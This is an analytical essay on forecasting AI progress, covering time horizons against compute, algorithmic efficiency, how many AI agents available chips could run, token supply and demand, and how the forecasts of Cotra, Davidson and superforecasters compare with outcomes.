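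Reasoning at run time also weakens the link between training compute and capability. Commenters on the regression of task length against compute pointed out that the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the trend of the earlier GPT models. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning helped as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. With a γ of 0.454, that would make horizons 2.8 times as long, a gain that would take about ten and a half months on the old trend. A forecast based only on training runs misses that gain and the extra cost of running the model.

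### Whether better algorithms need bigger runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed.

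Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Combined with the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate gains would suggest. Even with rough allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run, and extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. Developers also learned to balance model size against the amount of data, which multiplied the gain by another 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold, with the two large changes accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation.

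The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each token, gains about 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same series is always twice as efficient, so its measured rate of progress is zero. A forecaster who multiplies next year's compute by the 63% rate may be counting the benefit of larger runs twice.

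*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how this could affect capability estimates. It relates a model's capability score to the logarithm of its training compute, F, through a straight line:

capability = k × log F + b

Its main estimate assumes that better algorithms raise b, which helps small and large runs equally. If they raise k instead, larger runs gain more. With invented numbers, raising k from 2 to 2.2 cuts the compute needed by a factor of 66 for a run that used to need 10^20 FLOP, and by a factor of 231 for one that used to need 10^26. The Llama and Qwen test can't rule out that past algorithmic improvements raised k, because both families are transformers.

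If progress in algorithms depends on scale, a spending slowdown means developers both run fewer experiments and gain less from the improvements they find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the evidence for this dependence but offers another explanation for it. Researchers may have found algorithms that favor large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute became scarce, they might look for methods that work better in small runs, and estimates based on past data would then overstate the harm from a slowdown.

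### Spending and horizons by late 2026

OpenAI's compute spending has not slowed, since its commitments for 2026 are nearly three times what it paid Microsoft in 2025. This is consistent with the forecast, which predicts a slowdown starting around 2028. So far, however, horizons have grown faster than the proportional rule predicts.

| Period | Doubling time of horizons | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
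| Long-run average as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| First eight months of 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Estimate after METR's task update in early 2026 | 110 days | 10-fold |

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives the first three doubling times, and the last follows from the tenfold annual growth in *METR Time Horizons*. If OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold a year, the multiplier of 0.89 implies that horizons grew a little under fourfold a year.

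One explanation is that developers were expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base, so it could grow much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending.

It is now hard to check whether that slowdown has begun, because the test's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As of August 2026, the newest model it listed was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had added in May. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had already solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours.

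Later evaluations show no sign of a slowdown. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". METR (2026) then found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

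The strongest evidence against proportional growth comes from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast (interval about 1.3 to 3) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

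Under the proportional rule, doubling the pace would require Anthropic's research compute to grow, say, sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold. Its total compute bill is still growing only about fourfold a year. Moving chips from customers to research could explain part of the acceleration, but probably not for long, since research already used about 60% of compute in 2025. Outsiders can't examine the main evidence because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

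Performance on ordinary work may follow a different trend from performance on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make those horizons too short, and a few months of data from one company can't establish a trend. But if horizons on real work respond less to compute, γ is lower for that work than the Llama and Qwen test suggests, and forecasts of when AI can do month-long company projects should be later than the benchmark dates.

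## Estimating how many AI agents the available chips could run

Time horizons describe how long a task one AI system can complete. To forecast how many systems could work at once, a forecaster divides the capacity of the available chips by what one agent needs:

number of agents = chips × share used for agents × utilization × peak output per chip ÷ output per agent

Forecasters usually measure output in tokens. Writing for Epoch AI in October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated about 7 million digital workers at OpenAI. Their estimate includes a figure for almost every term in the calculation, and the values below are near the middle of its ranges.

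| Term | Value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 0.8–1.4 million |
| Share used to run models | 44% | |
| Utilization | 12% | 5–30% |
| Peak output per chip | 690 million tokens a day | 290 million–1.7 billion |
| Output per worker | 2.5 million tokens a day | 0.8–8 million |

The peak output assumes that GPT-5 needs 250 billion operations per token and that an H100 performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, which is common for running models. Multiplying the first four terms gives 40 trillion tokens a day, enough for 16 million workers. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. With the other inputs unchanged, the estimate rises to 25 million workers.

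Epoch AI's own figure is lower partly because it averages an estimate based on chips with one based on usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for outside programmers, that comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. But OpenAI's chips may have been able to produce more tokens than they were producing, so the average probably understates capacity.

### Why memory sets the limit

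Utilization is low partly because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with the KV cache, which holds the saved processing of all the text in a session. One read of the parameters serves every session in a batch, but each session's cache has to be read separately.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips would take to generate replies for 100 users with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Each user has supplied 8,000 tokens of text and wants 1,000 tokens in reply. At the rack's peak speeds, moving data takes 918 milliseconds and arithmetic takes at most 50, so chips with more FLOP per second would hardly speed up the replies.

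When a model reads a new prompt, however, it processes all the tokens in parallel, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can read. Agents avoid most of this work because they repeatedly use text that is already in the cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes coding workloads in which the cache already holds more than 95% of the input.

The cache also takes up memory. In an example from *Durable Agentic AI Sessions in GPU Memory* (2026), the model's parameters fill about 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. One agent's session grows to 854 megabytes and stays in memory until the task ends. The remaining 20 gigabytes would hold 23 such sessions, and doubling the chip's computing speed without adding memory would not increase that number.

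Longer sessions reduce the number further. Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes of cache per token, so a session with 128,000 tokens takes 4.5 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 such sessions, or 40 per chip. At a million tokens per session, only 5 fit on each chip. These limits account only for memory space, and the chips may support fewer sessions because they must also read the cache quickly enough for every user.

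### Epoch AI's count for 2027

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. They project memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, calculate how many GB300s (a recent Nvidia chip) that memory could supply, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. They count each continuously running session as one agent and assume models of the kind used in Claude Code or OpenAI Codex.

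The available chips could run an estimated 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week, Li and Bye equate them with 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model.

Both counts start from the same projected hardware, so most of the gap between them comes from how much hardware one agent needs. On these figures, an agent using a frontier model needs roughly 11 to 58 times as much as one using DeepSeek's. Developers of frontier models don't publish how many sessions they run per chip, so Epoch AI has to infer it from serving benchmarks and the cost of an agent-hour. That is probably the main reason for the fivefold range. If an agent-hour takes half as much hardware as a forecaster assumes, the same chips can run twice as many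 agents.

The estimate also assumes that all the chips run agents, although developers need some for research. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume that paying customers get only 20% of the total, which would give those customers 7 million to 34 million agents.

Epoch AI notes that its memory data tracks chips shipped, some of which may never enter service. Construction delays could also push part of the 2027 count into 2028.

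Capacity for running AI agents has recently grown faster than raw computing power. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index that combines computing speed with memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used that index and chip sales to find that capacity for agents grew 4.6 times while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

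If both rates continued for three years, a forecast based on FLOP would give less than a fifth of the true number of agents. But both rates cover only one year. The compute rate looks typical, since Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The 4.6 figure is less certain, because in May Epoch AI had modeled the world's capacity to run a fixed model as growing 3.4 times a year.

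### Why earlier counts disagree

Published estimates range from hundreds of thousands to billions of agents. The last column of this table converts them into equivalent numbers of full-time human workers, assuming that agents run nonstop and that a person thinks at 380 words a minute.

| Count | Hardware | One unit | Number | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 copies, quoted in *Counting AGIs* | The chips that trained GPT-4 | A copy writing 10 words a second | 300,000 | 2 million |
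| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | A person's working day | 7 million | 7 million |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's chips in late 2027 | A copy at 50 times human speed | 1 million | 210 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Memory shipped in 2025–2027 | A session running nonstop | 33–171 million | 140–700 million |

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 forum post, opens with the GPT-4 estimate and Amodei's prediction that the chips used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such predictions assume that the developer stops training and uses all its chips to run copies.

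AI 2027 assigns its copies a much smaller share. The company in the scenario uses about 900,000 H100-equivalents to run them, or roughly one chip per copy. The forecast calculates the number of copies from memory bandwidth. The same chips could in principle run more copies at a lower speed, so the "1 million" applies only at "50 times" human speed. The 210 million in the last column is adjusted only for hours and speed, and assumes that one very fast researcher can replace 50 ordinary ones. That is doubtful because research often involves waiting for experiments.

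Estimates of how many AI agents the same chips and model could run can vary with the number of tokens assumed for a given amount of work. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If one token replaces one token of human thought, a worker's day takes 240,000 tokens, and GPT-5's daily output would equal the work of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 0.8 million to 8 million tokens for a day's work, which would lower the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million people.

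Another method compares the chips' computing power with the brain's instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second, as Epoch AI assumes for comparison, OpenAI's chips matched only about 100,000 brains, or about a seventieth of the 7 million. This method depends on a guess about biology and uses no information about the model that is running.

The definition of a worker also depends on the job. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that there are 6.8 million digital employees, which produce as much code and as many documents as 68 million to 680 million people, or 10 to 100 people each. They lose this advantage in work that requires clicking through desktop software, where agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as the task needs and are no faster than a person. A company that wanted agents for both kinds of work would need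 a separate count for each.

### Whether demand will outgrow the chips

Counts of possible agents assume that the chips are available to run them. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis compared the world's capacity to produce tokens with the demand for them. Its supply estimate assumed that Kimi K2.6 ran on every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025, and that each user received at least 35 tokens a second. Those chips together had about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

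Epoch AI fitted the calculation to 111 benchmark runs on Nvidia chips to make it realistic. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of peak computing speed but only 30% of peak memory speed. The last column below shows the number of agents, which is the results divided by 35 tokens a second.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Agents at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
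| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Input length alone changes the count by a factor of 40. The middle row is close to the average for coding agents, although some sessions can reach several hundred thousand tokens.

Epoch AI estimated demand from several indirect measures. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI also extrapolated from heavy use at two companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple reportedly allowed some engineers $300 of tokens a day. If the 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers who use AI daily matched those rates, they would use 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

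The growth rates are better evidence of a coming shortage than the levels of supply and demand. Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, and demand was gaining on it by a factor of 2.9 a year. When demand overtakes supply depends heavily on what the 5 billion tokens include. If they are all output, demand passes the supply limit, which starts at 20 billion, after 1.3 years. But Google's figure very probably includes input, and the worldwide total may too. With eight input tokens for each output token, only about 560 million of the 5 billion are output, and demand takes 3.3 years to catch up.

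Token counts also exaggerate how fast agents' need for chips is growing. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read, which takes little arithmetic to process again but still occupies memory. Epoch AI's supply model treats each request as a single exchange, so agents that reuse saved text could get more output from the same chips than the table suggests.

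The estimate for engineers is the weakest of the demand figures. Apple's $300 is a limit on its engineers' spending, and many other engineers work for companies that would never allow that much.

The estimate could also understate the shortage, because many customers want larger models than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit margin while Kimi's price is close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run, and the same chips could produce only about a quarter as many tokens.

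The rise in chip rental prices by May 2026 is more direct evidence that computing power was already scarce, and it doesn't depend on how anyone defines a token.

### What a shortage does to a forecast

If a shortage doubles the price of an agent-hour, a fixed budget buys half as many hours, even though the chips can still run as many agents as before. A forecaster who starts from the number of chips may then get the total number of agents right but be wrong about which customers are running them. A forecaster who starts from customers' budgets also has to predict the price.

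Published prices may not show the shortage, because providers can ration use instead of raising prices. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas during peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Subscribers then pay the same price for less use. Moving work to quiet hours also raises utilization, so the same chips can run more agent-hours in a day.

Epoch AI expects scarcity to raise the price of the largest models and move everyday users to smaller ones. The total number of agents could then rise quickly while the number running frontier models hardly changes, so a forecast of agent numbers has to specify which models the agents run. Everyday users wouldn't necessarily end up with less capable models, because small models are improving fast enough to match older large ones.

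Serving and research also compete for the same chips. If a developer that used 60% of its compute for research, as Anthropic did in 2025, shifted 10 percentage points of that compute to serving customers, it could serve 25% more agents. Its research compute would fall by 17%, and if capability depends on research compute, its next models would improve more slowly. A forecaster counts the same chips twice by assigning all of them to research when predicting capability and then all of them to agents when predicting deployment.

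The shortage could also turn into a surplus. Li and Bye calculate that selling customers 20% of the compute in the October forecast at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At current prices, that would pay for 4% to 8% of the compute. Developers would then have to cut prices, use many more chips for research or leave some idle. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) sees a similar risk of overcapacity among memory manufacturers after the current shortage.

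### How much of the capacity employers will use

A count of sessions doesn't measure the quality of their work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff in November 2026. None of the models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An agent that falls short of that standard can still be useful, but someone usually has to check or finish its work.

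The need to check agents' work could also limit how many are used. The October forecast's agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If a person needs six minutes to review each hour of an agent's work, reviewing everything would take 14 million to 70 million full-time reviewers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Six minutes is an invented figure, and agents can check one another, but a company can't use far more agents than it can supervise unless it trusts unreviewed work.

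Employers also have to decide which tasks to hand over, give agents access to their systems and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. If they are right, the number of agents that chips could run will increasingly exceed the number that employers use.

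Software development is the hardest case for their argument. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions have come to dominate the traffic on chips that serve models since November 2025, and that OpenAI's business customers were spending more on agents than on ChatGPT by April 2026. But programmers already work on computers and can test an agent's code automatically. A hospital or a law firm would have to change much more before it could use agents on the same scale, so the speed of adoption in software is a poor guide to how fast the rest of the economy will adopt them.

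Chip rents and idle capacity will provide some evidence about which limit matters more. If organizations are the main obstacle, rents should fall as the hardware in Li and Bye's forecast arrives, even while models keep improving. Rents rose in early 2026, which suggests that chips were scarce then. But a few developers and their heaviest customers could have caused the shortage while most employers had barely started using AI agents.

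## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI, and Davidson's model gave 2043 for full automation of cognitive work. It is too early to say whether either date is right, but forecasters can already compare the forecasts' inputs with what happened. They need to check each input separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and produce an accurate date, and one wrong input can make the date wrong even if the others are right.

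### What forecasters expected the largest run to cost

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, including 80 superforecasters, who exchanged written arguments in teams. One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Hadshar reports a median of $35 million among the 30 or so superforecasters who answered, with a 90% range of $10 million to $70 million. Experts on catastrophic risks gave a median of $60 million. Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. The extra year explains little of the difference, since even if costs grew 2.4 times a year, $35 million would have become only $84 million.

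Most of the low forecasts started from current costs, which some teams put at about $10 million, and applied a modest multiplier. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* quotes the forecasters' reasons: technology companies were cutting budgets, developers were running short of text to train on, and the recent spending might have been "just researchers showing off". One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. Cotra had instead asked what a company with Google's resources could afford.

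OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament closed. Epoch AI estimates its amortized training cost at $40 million, above the superforecasters' median of $35 million for the end of 2024. The superforecasters expected the cost of the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, which implies about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $500 million.

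The Forecasting Research Institute later scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives results for several AI benchmarks but not for the cost question. Metaculus asked a similar question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, and recorded an answer of $178 million for the first year. The answer to the tournament's question depends on which cost is meant.

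| Cost in 2024 | Amount | Multiple of the $35 million forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, amortized | $50 million | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B at $2 per chip-hour | $62 million | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.5's final run at rental prices | about $390 million | 11 |
| Buying GPT-4.5's cluster | about $3.8 billion | 110 |
| All of OpenAI's research compute | about $5 billion | 140 |

Llama 3.1 405B is the most expensive 2024 model on Epoch AI's list of amortized costs, which doesn't include GPT-4.5. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The cluster figure uses the earlier estimate of $60,500 per chip, including servers and networking.

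GPT-4.5 probably finished training in September 2024, though OpenAI didn't release it until early 2025. Hadshar notes that the tournament's rules counted unreleased models, so the forecasts should be judged against this run. OpenAI rented nearly all its computing that year, so the rental price is the natural one to use. At that price, the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of 11. Amortized accounting would roughly halve the cost, but it would still be well above the top of their range. The cost would fall inside the range only if the cluster size, training duration and hourly price were all near the lowest estimates.

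The last two rows of the table measure different things. One covers a cluster that OpenAI could use again, and the other covers a research budget that paid for many experiments. The budget figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI had to guess that OpenAI was spreading part of the cost over two years. A three-year schedule would raise the total to $6 billion.

The superforecasters also underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts in the field gave 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which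 superforecasters kept underestimating benchmark progress in the second year while machine learning researchers' forecasts improved. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the tournament results, because the same superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 32 times as much in 2024 as they actually did.

The tournament's cost forecasts strongly affect predicted dates. Hadshar put its answers into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which resembles Cotra's but estimates the compute needed from scaling laws instead of the brain. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2036 to 2065, mainly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow only 6% to 11% a year. Epoch AI's default range of 34% to 91% was also too low, since the amortized cost of the largest runs has grown about 140% a year.

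### Cotra's inputs

In his 2026 review of biological anchors on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and FLOP per dollar but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. The table compares Cotra's original inputs for 2025 with figures for Grok 4, the most expensive training run on Epoch AI's list. The last two rows give the growth rates from Alexander's review, which apply to both Cotra and Davidson.

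| Input | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run, amortized | $1 billion | $500 million | 0.5 |
| Cost of the largest run, rented | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | 1.1 |
| FLOP per dollar, amortized | 4 × 10^17 | 10^18 | 2.5 |
| FLOP per dollar, rented | 4 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^17 | 1.1 |
| FLOP in the largest run | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.25 |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold | 2.3 |
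| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 3.0 |

The rental figures assume H100s at 25% utilization and $2 an hour, as in the earlier GPT-4o example. Across Denain and Wu's full ranges for utilization and hourly price, training Grok 4 on rented chips could have cost from $600 million to $2.8 billion.

Cotra's compute forecast was very accurate. The spending and FLOP per dollar behind it were also about right at rental prices, which Cotra used. On an amortized basis, the spending was too high by a factor of two and the FLOP per dollar too low by a factor of 2.5, so the two errors nearly canceled. Combining Cotra's spending with FLOP per dollar from an amortized series would have overestimated the run's compute by a factor of two.

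Cotra's 2022 revision made the compute forecast worse. At the new figure of 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a $1 billion run would use about eight times the compute of Grok 4. This is partly because Cotra had raised utilization to about 50%, while Denain and Wu's range for more recent training is 15% to 35%. Llama 3.1 405B got about 7.6 × 10^17 FLOP per amortized dollar, very close to the superforecasters' forecast of 7 × 10^17 for 2024. Hadshar judged in 2023 that Cotra's revised figure would prove more accurate than the superforecasters'. That may be true of the tournament question, which was about the retail price of a chip.

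Cotra predicted the 2025 figure of $1 billion more accurately than the costs leading up to it. Cotra thought it quite likely that someone would complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. The most expensive runs on Epoch AI's list up to those dates cost about $4 million, or perhaps $8 million at rental prices. The predictions also covered secret runs, so they may have been closer than this comparison suggests. But if the list is roughly complete, the 2025 prediction was close because costs started lower than Cotra thought and then grew faster.

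Cotra's forecast for growth after 2025 is harder to judge. It has spending double every two years, which gives $1.4 billion for 2026. That looks too high, since the most expensive known run as of July 2026 cost about $400 million by Poleg's inflation-adjusted estimate. But the amortized cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year, and if that growth continues, spending will soon exceed the forecast.

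### The error in algorithmic progress

An error in a growth rate distorts a forecast much more than an error in a starting level, because it compounds. If a forecaster starts with half the right amount of compute, the forecast is off by a factor of two every year. If the forecaster assumes that algorithms will improve 1.3-fold a year and they actually improve 3-fold, the forecast is off by a factor of 2.3 after one year and 65 after five.

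Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which implies that algorithms became 1.7 times as efficient each year, and then assumed a slower rate. Lowering the rate accounts for about a third of her error on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from relying on image recognition, where algorithms improved more slowly than they did for the most advanced language models. Alexander describes image recognition as an easy task where researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

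The superforecasters were somewhat closer than Cotra on efficiency. They expected the compute needed for the same image-recognition task to halve every 1.6 years, or 1.5-fold progress a year, because many of them extended the past trend or assumed it would slow only moderately. Their spending forecasts were far worse than Cotra's, which is one reason to doubt that either input is easier to forecast.

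Alexander's review may overstate the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected. It gives 3.6-fold a year, the same figure it gives for the growth in physical compute that Epoch AI measured. The match could be a coincidence, but Cotra's rates after 2025 combine to at most 2.6-fold, and John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model gives about 2.5-fold for its original settings. If those figures are the right comparison, the forecasts for physical compute were also too low, and algorithms account for less of the total error than Alexander suggests.

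Alexander also treats the length of training runs as a separate factor, which Cotra and Davidson ignored. A longer run gets more computation from the same chips, so a forecast that starts from the price of a cluster should include this factor. Adding it to a forecast that starts from rental or amortized costs would count it twice, because those costs already rise with every extra day of training.

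He argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor only partly supports this. That anchor needs 75 million times the effective compute affordable in 2025, a gap that closes in about 19 years at Cotra's rates. Raising algorithmic progress to 3-fold a year shortens this to 10.5 years, or 2035. But Cotra also capped the total gain from algorithms at 1,000-fold for this anchor. At the faster rate, algorithms reach that cap after about six years, and the gap takes 18 years to close. Correcting the rate without raising the cap would therefore have moved the date by only about a year.

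The 3-fold figure in Alexander's comparison may be too low. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is 10-fold a year, and at that rate algorithmic progress would reach Cotra's 1,000-fold limit in three years.

### The 2025 rerun of takeoff speeds

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers. The report card Alexander cites appears to be Crox's update, although Crox compares 2.5-fold growth in effective compute with about 12-fold growth, not 3.6-fold with 10.7-fold. The 2030 date also depends on Crox's change to a second input, the amount of compute that full automation requires.

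| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original interactive model | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Average of Crox's three scenarios | about 2030 |

The scenarios in the last row range from 2026 to 2035. They vary the compute requirement and how much growth slows down.

Measured growth rates alone therefore move the date by a little over five years. Crox's estimate that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research reduced the requirement 5,000-fold. Crox supported the estimate with research benchmark results and interviews with researchers, but nobody had measured the percentage.

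The effects of the two changes overlap because a lower requirement saves fewer years when growth is fast. A 5,000-fold reduction saves about nine years if growth is 2.5-fold a year, but less than three and a half if it is 12-fold. Each change's share of the difference therefore depends on which is made first. Averaged over both orders, the new growth rates account for roughly four of the eleven years between 2040 and late 2028, and the guess about automation accounts for roughly seven.

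This makes the rerun weaker evidence that Davidson's model was structured soundly and only needed better data. With Epoch AI's growth rates and Davidson's requirement, the model still gives a date of late 2034.

### Whether spending is easier to forecast

Cotra forecast spending well, but the tournament's forecasters answered a similar question two years later, with more data, and missed by a factor of 11. Cotra's success therefore doesn't show that cost inputs are reliable in general. The method probably mattered more than the choice of input. Cotra reasoned from what companies could afford and stood to gain, while many superforecasters reasoned from recent training costs.

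A survey from the start of 2025 supports the same conclusion. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected predictions for the end of that year from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers with the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended AI research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 40% | 40.7% |
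| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated revenue figure of $4.7 billion as a starting point. Epoch AI calculates that even if they had started from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic forecasters assumed would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Because developers use revenue to pay for chips and to persuade investors, a forecaster who underestimates revenue will probably underestimate compute spending too.

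Insiders' forecasts can be more accurate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. The company's leaked accounts show $10.6 billion in payments to Microsoft under research and development, so the projection was about 15% too low. Contracts and budgets had already determined much of that spending, but nobody has a comparable document for forecasting next year's algorithms.

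The apparent contrast between spending and efficiency also depends on how researchers measure efficiency. Suppose one model reaches a certain score with 10^25 FLOP, and outsiders estimate that another reaches it two years later with 10^24. By that estimate, algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold, or 3.2-fold a year. If the newer model used twice as much compute as estimated, efficiency rose only fivefold, or 2.2-fold a year. Undercounting the newer model's compute therefore overstates the efficiency gain, and developers rarely publish how much compute their best models used.

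Such errors do little harm while both trends continue, because underestimating growth in compute and overestimating growth in efficiency cancel when the two are multiplied. They matter when a forecaster assumes that one trend will change. Effective growth of 10.7-fold a year could come from 3.6-fold more compute and 3-fold better algorithms, or from 5-fold more compute and 2.1-fold better algorithms. If growth in physical compute slowed to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year in the first case and 3.2-fold in the second.

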